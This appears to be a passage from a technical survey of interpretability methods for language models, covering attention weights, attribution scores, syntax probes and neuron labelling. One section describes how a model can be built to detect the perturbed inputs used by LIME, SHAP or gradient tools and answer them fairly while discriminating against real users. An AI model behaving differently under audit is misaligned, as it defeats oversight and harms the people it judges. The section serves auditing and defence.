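The weights in the worked example of softmax were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token's vector has a length of 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.067. If the second token's vector has a length of 2, it contributes a vector of length 0.48, about seven times as long. A heat map of the weights would still shade the first token darkest.

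Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes separator tokens that mark where a paragraph ends. Earlier researchers had found that these tokens receive very high weights, but that changing the weights did not affect BERT's predictions. The new measurements explain why. The vectors at separators tend to be short where the weights are high (a rank correlation of -0.69), so the two largely cancel and little information passes. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, which reduces their influence. The length of a word's vector had a correlation of 0.75 with the word's rarity, while its attention weight had almost none (0.06), so a map of weights does not show this effect.

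Kobayashi and colleagues matched words to their translations in a German-to-English transformer more accurately with the lengths of the weighted vectors than with the weights. The thick line to "dunkel" in the translation example showed only a weight, so the weighted vector may still have been short. Length is also an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and later layers may not use the head's output.

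### Weight that collects on the first token

Separators in BERT are an early example of attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this token receives 20–50% of all attention in some cases, even when it only marks the start of the text.

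The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere. For instance, a head that links closing brackets to opening ones has nothing to link in a sentence without brackets. If it gives the first token a score of 4 and nine other tokens a score of 0, the first token receives 86% of the weight. When that token's value vector is short, the head has almost no effect.

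The first position suits this purpose because the mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later token can attend to the first one, but the first one cannot receive information from them. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the sink to a small group of components spanning two blocks of the model and found that it arises from this structure alone, independently of the token's meaning.

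Sinks vary in strength between heads. *Surgery* (2026) finds a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) finds that sinks can also move in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes. The sink often shifts between tokens with little meaning, such as blank spaces. The sink token's vector is consistently the shortest in the text, much as Kobayashi and colleagues found for separators.

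Some researchers now doubt that sinks do nothing. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent arguments that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. A sink that forms later in the sequence, for example on a blank patch of an image, could have gathered such information from the prompt, but a fixed start marker in first place could not, because the mask stops it from attending to anything that follows.

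Leaving the first token out of the picture creates a different problem. Suppose that token has a weight of 0.60 and the next highest weight is 0.10. If the program rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, the 0.10 becomes 0.25, and a head that was mostly idle appears to be concentrating on a word.

### Does more attention change what a chatbot does?

Two papers from 2026 compare attention with behaviour in models that generate text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages don't suggest that the model fails because it overlooks "Do not" or attends too much to the forbidden word. A heat map of them would look the same whether or not the model obeyed.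 The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, which shows where information could flow but not whether the model uses it.

These figures are averages over many heads, so they can hide a single head that matters. In a model with 1,000 heads, one head that shifted half its attention to "Do not" would raise the average by only 0.0005.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention a model gave to five kinds of intervention. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. The comparison covers 36 matched cases and one layer, so it adds only modestly to the evidence. Still, both results suggest that the gap between attention and output is not limited to the small recurrent networks of 2019.

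### Scoring "not good"

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) instead recommends a salience score, which estimates how much each input word affected the output. This is closer to what readers assume the shading means, but "affected" can mean several things.

A hypothetical model rates the positivity of a text from 0 to 1. It gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.4 to "not", 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to "not good". The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and subtract the new rating from the original. Deleting "not" raises the rating from 0.1 to 0.9, so "not" scores -0.8. Deleting "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" scores -0.3. By this definition, "good" made the phrase more negative. If we instead start from an empty text and add one word, "good" scores +0.4 and "not" scores -0.1.

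Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a payout among players, average a word's effect over every order in which the words could arrive. With two words there are two orders, so the value for "not" is

$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.4-0.5)+(0.1-0.9)\big]=-0.45$$

The same calculation for "good" gives +0.05. The two values add up to -0.40, the difference between the ratings of the phrase and the empty text.

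| Definition of importance | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the word to an empty text | -0.10 | +0.40 |
| Effect of the word on the full phrase | -0.80 | -0.30 |
| Shapley value | -0.45 | +0.05 |

If blue marks positive scores and red marks negative ones, "good" would be blue by the first definition, red by the second and almost white by the third, even though all three scores are calculated correctly for the same model.

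None of them shows that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". If the effects of the two words simply added up, "not good" would have a rating of 0.8. The actual rating is 0.7 lower because of how the words interact. The Shapley calculation assigns half of this interaction to each word, so the picture doesn't show it separately. A second model might rate "not" at 0.05, "good" at 0.55 and "not good" at 0.1, with no interaction. Its Shapley values would also be -0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", so the two pictures would be identical, even though the first model rates "good" at 0.9 and the second rates it close to neutral.

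Exact Shapley values also require a rating for every combination of words. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 combinations, so practical tools estimate the values from a sample of them.

LIME builds the simpler stand-in that Atakishiyev and colleagues define in their formula. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a sum in which every word has a fixed score. For "not good", with equal weight on all four versions, the best fit again gives -0.45 and +0.05. Its predictions miss the model's rating by 0.175 on every version, because a sum of separate scores cannot reproduce the interaction between the two words. Showing this error beside the shaded text would at least warn readers that the scores leave something out.

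Gradient methods do not remove words. They calculate how fast the output changes as the numbers in a word's vector change. To see what this involves, imagine fading each word in gradually, with n and g running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "not" and "good":

$$f(n,g)=0.5-0.1n+0.4g-0.7ng$$

This formula reproduces the four ratings. When both words are fully present, the gradient is -0.8 for "not" and -0.3 for "good", the same as the effects of deletion. Integrated gradients, another method, averages the gradient from a blank input to the full text. This gives -0.45 and +0.05, the same as the Shapley values. Averaging is meant for cases where a model's output is already so close to certainty that a small change in the input makes no difference. In a real network, the relationship between input and output is far less regular, and the methods can all give different results.

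Each word has a vector with hundreds of entries, and a gradient method produces a number for each entry. Whoever makes the picture has to combine these numbers into one score per word. If a word's gradient had just two entries, 3 and -3, their mean would be 0 and the word would stay white, but the gradient's length would be about 4.2 and the word would be dark. Bastings and colleagues count six versions of the plain gradient method and eight of integrated gradients, which differ in choices such as what counts as a blank input. LIME requires a similar choice between deleting a word and replacing it with a placeholder. A caption that names only the method therefore leaves out choices that may determine the colours.

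### Planting the answer

To find out which methods are faithful, researchers must already know what determines a model's predictions. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting shortcuts in the training data. They took three collections of texts, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and added invented tokens that determine the label. In the simplest version, one token always means a positive label and another a negative one. In a second version, those tokens count only if a third token is also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

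The altered texts made each training set 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, the BERT models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in those texts predicted the label, so the BERT models must have relied on the planted tokens.

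A good method should rank the planted tokens first. One measure is the share of planted tokens among the top scores. If the shortcut has two tokens and only one is among the two darkest words, the method scores 0.5 on that text. Another measure is how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the planted tokens.

Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, and a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as how to condense a gradient into one score could make a large difference. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend planting the kind of shortcut one suspects and choosing the method that finds it.

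This is much stronger evidence than asking people whether the shading looks sensible, but it applies to shortcuts that consist of particular words. When the order of two tokens decides the label, even a method with a perfect score shades both tokens in positive and negative texts alike, so the reader can see which words mattered and still miss the rule. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about grammar or position from a dozen highlighted texts.

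### Shading that someone has tampered with

A planted-shortcut test assumes that nobody has built the model to deceive the method. Braşoveanu and Andonie's warning that LIME and SHAP are easy to fool rests on work by Slack and colleagues (2020). Both tools test a model on texts with words missing, which look unlike anything a person would write. A dishonest lender could in principle build a system that detects such texts and gives fair answers to them, while discriminating against real applicants. The shading would then highlight income and debts, and an auditor would find nothing wrong.

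Gradients can also be tampered with. According to Braşoveanu and Andonie, Wang and colleagues (2020) manipulated almost all the explanations produced by a toolkit called Interpret, for example by giving irrelevant words large gradients. Similarly, the second network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained changes the attention map but keeps the outputs. An auditor who receives a shaded text from the company under investigation should therefore ask for access to the model and run tests that the company did not choose.

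### Shading a whole answer

A classifier produces one output to explain, but a chatbot makes a separate prediction for every token. An answer of 200 tokens therefore needs 200 shaded texts, and the input for each prediction includes the words the model has already written. If a chatbot writes "The capital of France is Paris", the shading for "Paris" may fall on "capital" in the answer and leave the user's question almost white. A tool can add up the scores over the whole answer, but then a word that mattered greatly to one token may be only faintly shaded.

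*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods adapted to generated text. Most of its examples use older models such as GPT-2. One method, TextGenSHAP, estimates Shapley values for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Bastings and colleagues' results come from classifiers, so they cannot settle which of these methods to trust. Researchers could extend their protocol by training a chatbot to change its answer whenever a planted phrase appears in the prompt, then checking whether the phrase is shaded.

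Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some respond too little to changes in the model's parameters. If a map stays the same when the model changes, it cannot explain that model. Barez and colleagues recommend these methods for debugging and for deciding what to investigate further, but they look to the model's internal computation to explain how it uses the words it has read.

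## Grammar found in BERT's attention and word vectors

Patterns inside a model can look more meaningful than they are. In a grid of attention weights, dark cells that seem to link each object to its verb might instead link every word to the word two places back, where the verb often stands, as in "read the letter". A few example sentences aren't enough to tell which pattern the cells show.

Linguists have labelled large amounts of text for their own purposes. The Penn Treebank, published in 1993, contains Wall Street Journal articles with their grammatical structure marked. Researchers convert these annotations into dependency trees, in which every word except one depends on another word. In "She read the letter", "She" and "letter" depend on "read", and "the" depends on "letter". The labels were made independently of BERT, so anyone who sees a pattern in BERT can count how often it agrees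 with them.

### Attention heads that follow one relation

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether each of the 144 attention heads in the base-sized BERT matched grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction, ignoring BERT's special tokens. They then checked whether the treebank linked the two words by a given relation, such as the one between a verb and its object.

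English word order is regular enough that a simple rule, such as "always pick the word two places to the left", also scores well, so each head was compared with the best rule of this kind.

| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun ("the letter") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and object ("read the letter") | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and object ("in the garden") | 76.3% | 34.6% |
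| Subject and verb ("she read") | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Verb and particle ("gave up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun and noun ("letter box") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The particle head has the highest accuracy in the table, but a rule that ignores meaning and grammar comes within eight points of it. The head for objects is more impressive, beating this kind of rule by almost 47 points. For two nouns in a row, the best head leads by only 0.2 points. That margin could easily be luck, since each winner is the best of 144 heads tested in two directions.

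No single head does well on grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues point out that their example pictures show relations on which heads do particularly well, and that for many others BERT is only slightly more accurate than the positional rule. One head links pronouns and other repeated mentions to what they refer to, and is right 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a system of hand-written rules and 27% for always choosing the nearest mention.

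To measure how much grammatical information the heads hold together, Clark and colleagues trained a small program to combine their attention weights, along with some information about the words themselves. In 77% of cases, the program correctly identified the word that a given word depends on. The score was 58% with only the words and the distances between them, and 30% with attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights. They present this as evidence of what BERT has learned, which is a separate question from whether attention explains a particular decision.

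### A tree measured from the vectors

The program that combined the heads is a probe, a small model trained to read a property from a language model's internal numbers. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used one to look for entire trees in the vectors that BERT computes for the words of a sentence. Their probe is a single matrix, B, that turns each vector into a new one. It measures the squared distance between two words as

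$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors of the two words at one layer. The formula subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares every entry and adds up the squares. Training adjusts B to bring this number as close as possible to the number of steps between the words in the treebank's tree. The same B is used for every sentence, and BERT itself stays unchanged.

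The sentence "Dogs that bark bite" is short enough to work by hand. "Dogs" depends on "bite", "bark" depends on "Dogs", and "that" depends on "bark". Suppose a model gave the words these invented vectors, and that B simply drops the last entry:

| Word | Vector | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| that | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| bark | (1, 1, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 0) |
| bite | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |

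The last entry marks verbs. In the original vectors it dominates, so the squared distance is 2 between "bark" and "bite" but 26 between "Dogs" and "bite". After applying B, the squared distances equal the numbers of steps in the tree: 1 for Dogs–bite, Dogs–bark and that–bark, 2 for Dogs–that and bark–bite, and 3 for that–bite.

To draw the tree, a program links the closest pairs of words first and skips any link that would close a loop. Here it draws the three links of length 1 and stops. If the probe had given a distance of 2.4 between "Dogs" and "bite" instead of 1, the program would have linked "bark" to "bite", and two of the three links would be right.

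This procedure produces a tree from any set of distances, even random ones, so the drawing is not evidence until someone scores its accuracy. Short examples also make the probe look more accurate than it is. Four words can form only 16 different trees, and a tree picked at random gets half its links right on average. With 20 words, the average falls to 10%.

On the treebank's test sentences, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from layer 15 of the larger BERT. Linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9%. The strongest baseline, at 59.8%, was ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018, with random weights in the layer that mixes in context. With trained weights, that layer reached 77.0%. Hewitt and Manning also found that the trees stopped improving once B produced about 64 to 128 numbers per word from BERT's 1,024.

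The links have no direction or label. A second probe estimates how deep each word lies in the tree. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other, so these estimates give the link a direction. The probe identified the word at the top of the tree in 90.1% of sentences for the larger BERT, against 64.4% for the random ELMo layer.

Hewitt's blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four steps apart in the tree, while "chef" is one step from "was". A picture of the tree therefore makes it clear that the chef was out of food. The post also shows sentences in which the probe links a subject to its verb across several intervening nouns but attaches "the" to a verb, a mistake an ordinary parser would never make.

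### Whose grammar is it?

Researchers train a probe on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, so it might learn the grammar from those labels and use the model's vectors only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "the" might count as a plural noun wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned these labels in advance, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The gap between the probe's scores on real and random labels, called selectivity, indicates how far to trust its score on the real labels.

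On ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the network can memorise almost any labels. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, the network scored slightly higher with an arbitrary rule (93.0%) than with English grammar (92.3%).

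The choice of measure can also change where a property seems to be stored. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). A chart of probe accuracy by layer would therefore peak at a different layer from a chart of selectivity.

This objection applies less to the structural probe. The probe has only one matrix, and it scored 59.8% on the random ELMo layer with the same training labels, so the labels alone cannot account for its 82.5% on BERT.

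*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has one fixed label in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in their 2026 survey.

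Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the length of a message. Suppose Alice knows every word's part of speech, Bob has only the model's vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With no probe, each label costs about 5.5 bits, because there are 45 to choose from. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, the cost is

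$$-\log_2 p$$

or 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when it is 0.9. The message also has to include the cost of the probe itself. A probe that works by memorising a long list is expensive to send, while one that has found a simple regularity is cheap.

For ELMo's first layer, a flexible probe scored 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on random ones. The messages differed far more in length, at 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. Voita and Titov found that message length, unlike accuracy, stayed stable across ten probe designs, which removes much of the guesswork about how powerful a probe should be.

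### Trees for sentences without meaning

A probe could also find the right links from word meanings, without any grammar. In "The dog chased the ball", someone who knew only that dogs chase and balls get chased could work out which words belong together. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested for this by replacing words with invented ones that keep the grammatical endings. "Dogs that bark bite" might become "Plons that frake snill", which has the same tree but no word meanings for the probe to use.

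They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense. The probe that learns to produce correct trees directly lost 15.4 percentage points on average across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, but still beat the strongest baseline by 20.4 points on BERT. The structural probe did worse. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the distances between words, BERT's lead over a tree based only on sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell below a baseline that links neighbouring words.

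The tests show that a plausible tree for an ordinary sentence can depend partly on the sentence's meaning, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks grammar. The probes were trained on meaningful sentences, so they may have come to rely on meaning even if a purely grammatical signal was available. Training them on nonsense as well would be a fairer test, but it would have required more invented words than the researchers had. BERT had also never seen the invented words, so their unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop.

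### Removing the information

Even a perfect probe shows only that a model's vectors contain grammatical information. Later steps in the model may not use it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed information from BERT's final vectors and checked whether its predictions changed. They trained a linear probe to find a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

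A probe could detect whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at reproducing words it could see, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. So BERT's last step depends on parts of speech but apparently not on where phrases begin, though a probe can detect both. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment could not detect.

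Their method deleted 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries to erase grammatical relations, and damage on that scale would impair any model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones, so the older method gave no evidence that BERT used those properties.

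They then tried methods that delete less information. One, mean projection, calculates the average vector for each label, such as "subject", and deletes only the direction that separates it from the average of all the others. For grammatical relations, this meant deleting 41 directions.

| Property removed | Accuracy after mean projection | After the same number of random deletions |
|---|---|---|
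| Grammatical relation | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The effects are smaller than those reported in 2020 but easier to attribute to grammar, because random deletion now has almost no effect. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the missing labels back to the model and retrained its later part, accuracy rose to about 97% for all three properties. This is the best evidence in this section that BERT uses the grammar that probes find in it.

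### Larger models, and what the average hides

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues asked whether models with more accurate syntax trees are better at grammar. Manning, who helped design the structural probe, was a co-author. The team trained three kinds of probe on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, then gave the models pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

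The structural probe's score accounted for only about 5% of the differences between models, which could be chance (p = 0.12). For some hard pairs, the team checked whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. This result matched whether the model passed in only 40–60% of cases. Probe and test scores did correlate for sentences with words like "himself". The team treats this correlation with caution because a control probe trained on word meaning also tracked scores on an unrelated test of irregular word forms.

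This makes the tree a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend testing grammatical ability directly. Because the comparison is between models, it doesn't show that any one model doesn't use its tree. A sample of 32 models could also be too small to detect a modest relationship.

An average score may also not show which parts of a tree are reliable. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each grammatical relation separately in five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Accuracy dropped steeply as the distance between the two words grew to a few places, then levelled off. The probes did best on fixed expressions and worst on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Rarity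 doesn't explain the low scores on these links, because some equally rare relations scored far higher. The probes also did worse on relations with a wide variety of governing words. Short links in such a tree are therefore more reliable than long ones, which are often what makes a sentence hard to understand.

Researchers now apply these methods to newer models and other questions. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses the structural probe to look for distinctions from a different theory of grammar, and finds differences of roughly 5–20% of the usual distance between the words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states will help a model solve a task. Early states help more often than late ones,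 so a probe could score well just by recognising position. To rule this out, the controls shuffle the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main comparison score higher than these controls. Both models are much smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026, whose activations developers do not generally let outsiders read.

### Flat maps and the distances on them

Two-dimensional maps of word vectors usually come from t-SNE or a newer method, UMAP. Brath and colleagues say such maps can be used to check whether inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors. Unlike the structural probe, these methods don't use labels, so they cannot learn the grammar from an annotator. But they may not show grammar if something else dominates the vectors. In the "Dogs that bark bite" example, a map that keeps the closest pairs together would put "bark" beside "bite" and would not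 show the tree.

Some distances are unavoidably distorted when 768 dimensions are reduced to two. In 768 dimensions, 769 clusters can all be equally far from one another, but on a page only three can. With four, some pairs must look further apart than others, and the viewer may mistake the difference for a real relationship.

t-SNE deals with this by concentrating on near neighbours. Before scaling the results into shares, it gives each pair of points a weight of

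$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where x_i and x_j are the original vectors and σ_i sets how far point i's neighbourhood reaches. If σ_i is 1, a point at distance 1 has a weight of 0.61. At distance 5 the weight is about 0.000004, and at distance 10 it is about 2 × 10⁻²². Both of the last two are practically zero, so the method has almost no information with which to place the second cluster twice as far away as the first. It then arranges the dots to reproduce these shares, using a rule that pushes moderately distant points further apart. That rule helps to open the white gaps that make clusters look so distinct.

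Cluster size is also unreliable. t-SNE adjusts σ_i so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which makes tight and loose groups look similar on the map. UMAP calls for similar caution because it also starts from each point's nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and measures distance relative to the closest one. The user chooses the neighbourhood size in both methods, and a small value can split one continuous group into several clusters, so there is little reason to trust a cluster that appears at only one setting.

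Other methods have different trade-offs. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, so it doesn't stretch gaps, but distinct groups may land on top of each other. Clark and colleagues mapped BERT's 144 attention heads with multidimensional scaling, which approximates all the distances, including long ones. Heads from the same layer often ended up close together.

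Linguistic labels give researchers a check on such maps that they would otherwise lack. They can colour the dots by part of speech, then return to the original vectors and count how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours share its label. If nouns form a cluster on the map but their nearest neighbours among the original vectors are mostly verbs, flattening the vectors created the cluster.

A chart can also avoid flattening, and the accidental clusters it can create, by showing scores calculated from the full vectors. Brath and colleagues reproduce one such chart by Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022), whose tool LMFingerprints scores how BERT's vectors change from layer to layer. The chart gives each word one score per layer for how similar its vectors are across different sentences. Most words' vectors become less similar in later layers as BERT mixes in context, but those for numbers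 remain quite similar. Brath and colleagues take this to mean that BERT adapts numbers less. This interpretation still needs a control, because numbers may occur in more uniform contexts, such as dates and prices, than the words beside them on the chart.

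## Labelling a neuron or feature by its strongest examples

A probe can only find a property that somebody has already labelled. To discover what a model represents without choosing a property first, researchers often pick one neuron or feature, run a large collection of text through the model and read the sentences that activate it most strongly. If those sentences have something in common, they take that to be what the neuron or feature represents. The resulting display, a short label above a list of examples, is easy to read and requires no knowledge of linguistics.

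### Three meanings for one neuron

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT puts a marker at the start of every input, and the vector at that position commonly serves as a summary of the whole sentence. They treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron.

The top sentences for neuron 221 in the same model differed across three datasets. Those from Quora were questions about songs, such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?", and on their own would have suggested the label "song titles". Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

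To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora (the Quora questions, the novels and two sets drawn from Wikipedia) through BERT. They then made sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences picked at random. A random direction is a weighted sum of all 768 entries with randomly chosen weights. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

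| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| The top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns also depended on the corpus. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues refer to 25 neurons, but their counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so they probably averaged over fewer neurons.

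### Why random directions look meaningful

The random draws show how often people see a pattern merely because a corpus repeats the same topics. This repetition can't be the full explanation, since 80% is far above 14%. With only this comparison, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence that BERT's neurons have meanings.

The results for random directions undermine that conclusion. Training may have made a BERT neuron stand for something, but nobody trained the random directions to pick out anything. Yet their top sentences formed patterns just as often as the neurons' did. When both annotators saw a pattern, it covered about seven of the ten sentences for both neurons and random directions. So we should expect a clear pattern at the top of a neuron's list whether or not the neuron has a meaning of its own.

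To see how this can happen, suppose that sentence vectors have only two entries, and that a corpus contains song questions near (4, 1), maths questions near (-2, 3) and requests for relationship advice near (-1, -4). A neuron that outputs the first entry gives them scores of about 4, -2 and -1, so its top ten sentences are all about songs. A random direction with weights of -0.6 and 0.8 gives them about -1.6, 3.6 and -2.6, so its top ten are all about maths. Some cluster will lie furthest along almost any direction, so the top sentences will resemble one another. If the corpus is instead a collection of novels, with no song questions but a cluster near (2, 2) about characters emptying their pockets, the neuron's top ten will come from that cluster.

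Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes, two of which appear in the example. One is that each corpus covers a narrow slice of English. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so the four corpora occupy different regions. The other is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The distances between the top sentences overlapped more with the distances between a sentence and its nearest neighbours in sets where annotators saw a pattern (0.026) than in sets where they did not (0.010). This evidence is weaker, because both overlaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1.

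The last cause is the annotators. One recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25.

Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. A single Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the ten strongest examples for 56 neurons, and the most atypical 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most atypical 10%.

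They distinguish three ways a model may represent a concept. For a global concept, moving in one direction from any starting point leads to more sentences about, say, mathematics. For a dataset-level concept, this holds only in the region where one corpus lies. A local concept is a cluster with no such direction. The ten top sentences can look the same in all three cases, but only a global concept justifies a label that will hold on new text.

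BERT does seem to have some global concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four corpora into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each band. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce across four corpora, but most of the regularities found in one corpus did not extend to the others.

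A reader who sees only the top ten sentences can also miss a real meaning. If a direction mixes ten global concepts, each sentence may illustrate a different one, and the reader would see no pattern.

### From neurons to features

Researchers now rarely expect one neuron to represent one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a popular explanation, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons. These directions can overlap without much confusion because only a few concepts matter for any one piece of text.

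A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation vector x from the language model, turns it into a much longer list of feature values z, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function f sets most of the values to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make the following quantity small:

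$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the vector. The second adds up the feature values, and λ sets the weight of that sum.

For example, an autoencoder with feature directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the vector (3, 4) exactly as either 3A + 4B or 5C. The feature values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the training penalty favours C. A display would then show one active feature, although two would rebuild the vector equally well. The penalty's preference for C does not show whether the language model uses C as a unit.

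### Looking up a concept

Autoencoders produce so many features that nobody could label them all by hand. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows each feature's strongest examples beside a label that a language model wrote after reading them. For the autoencoders discussed next, the examples come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels.

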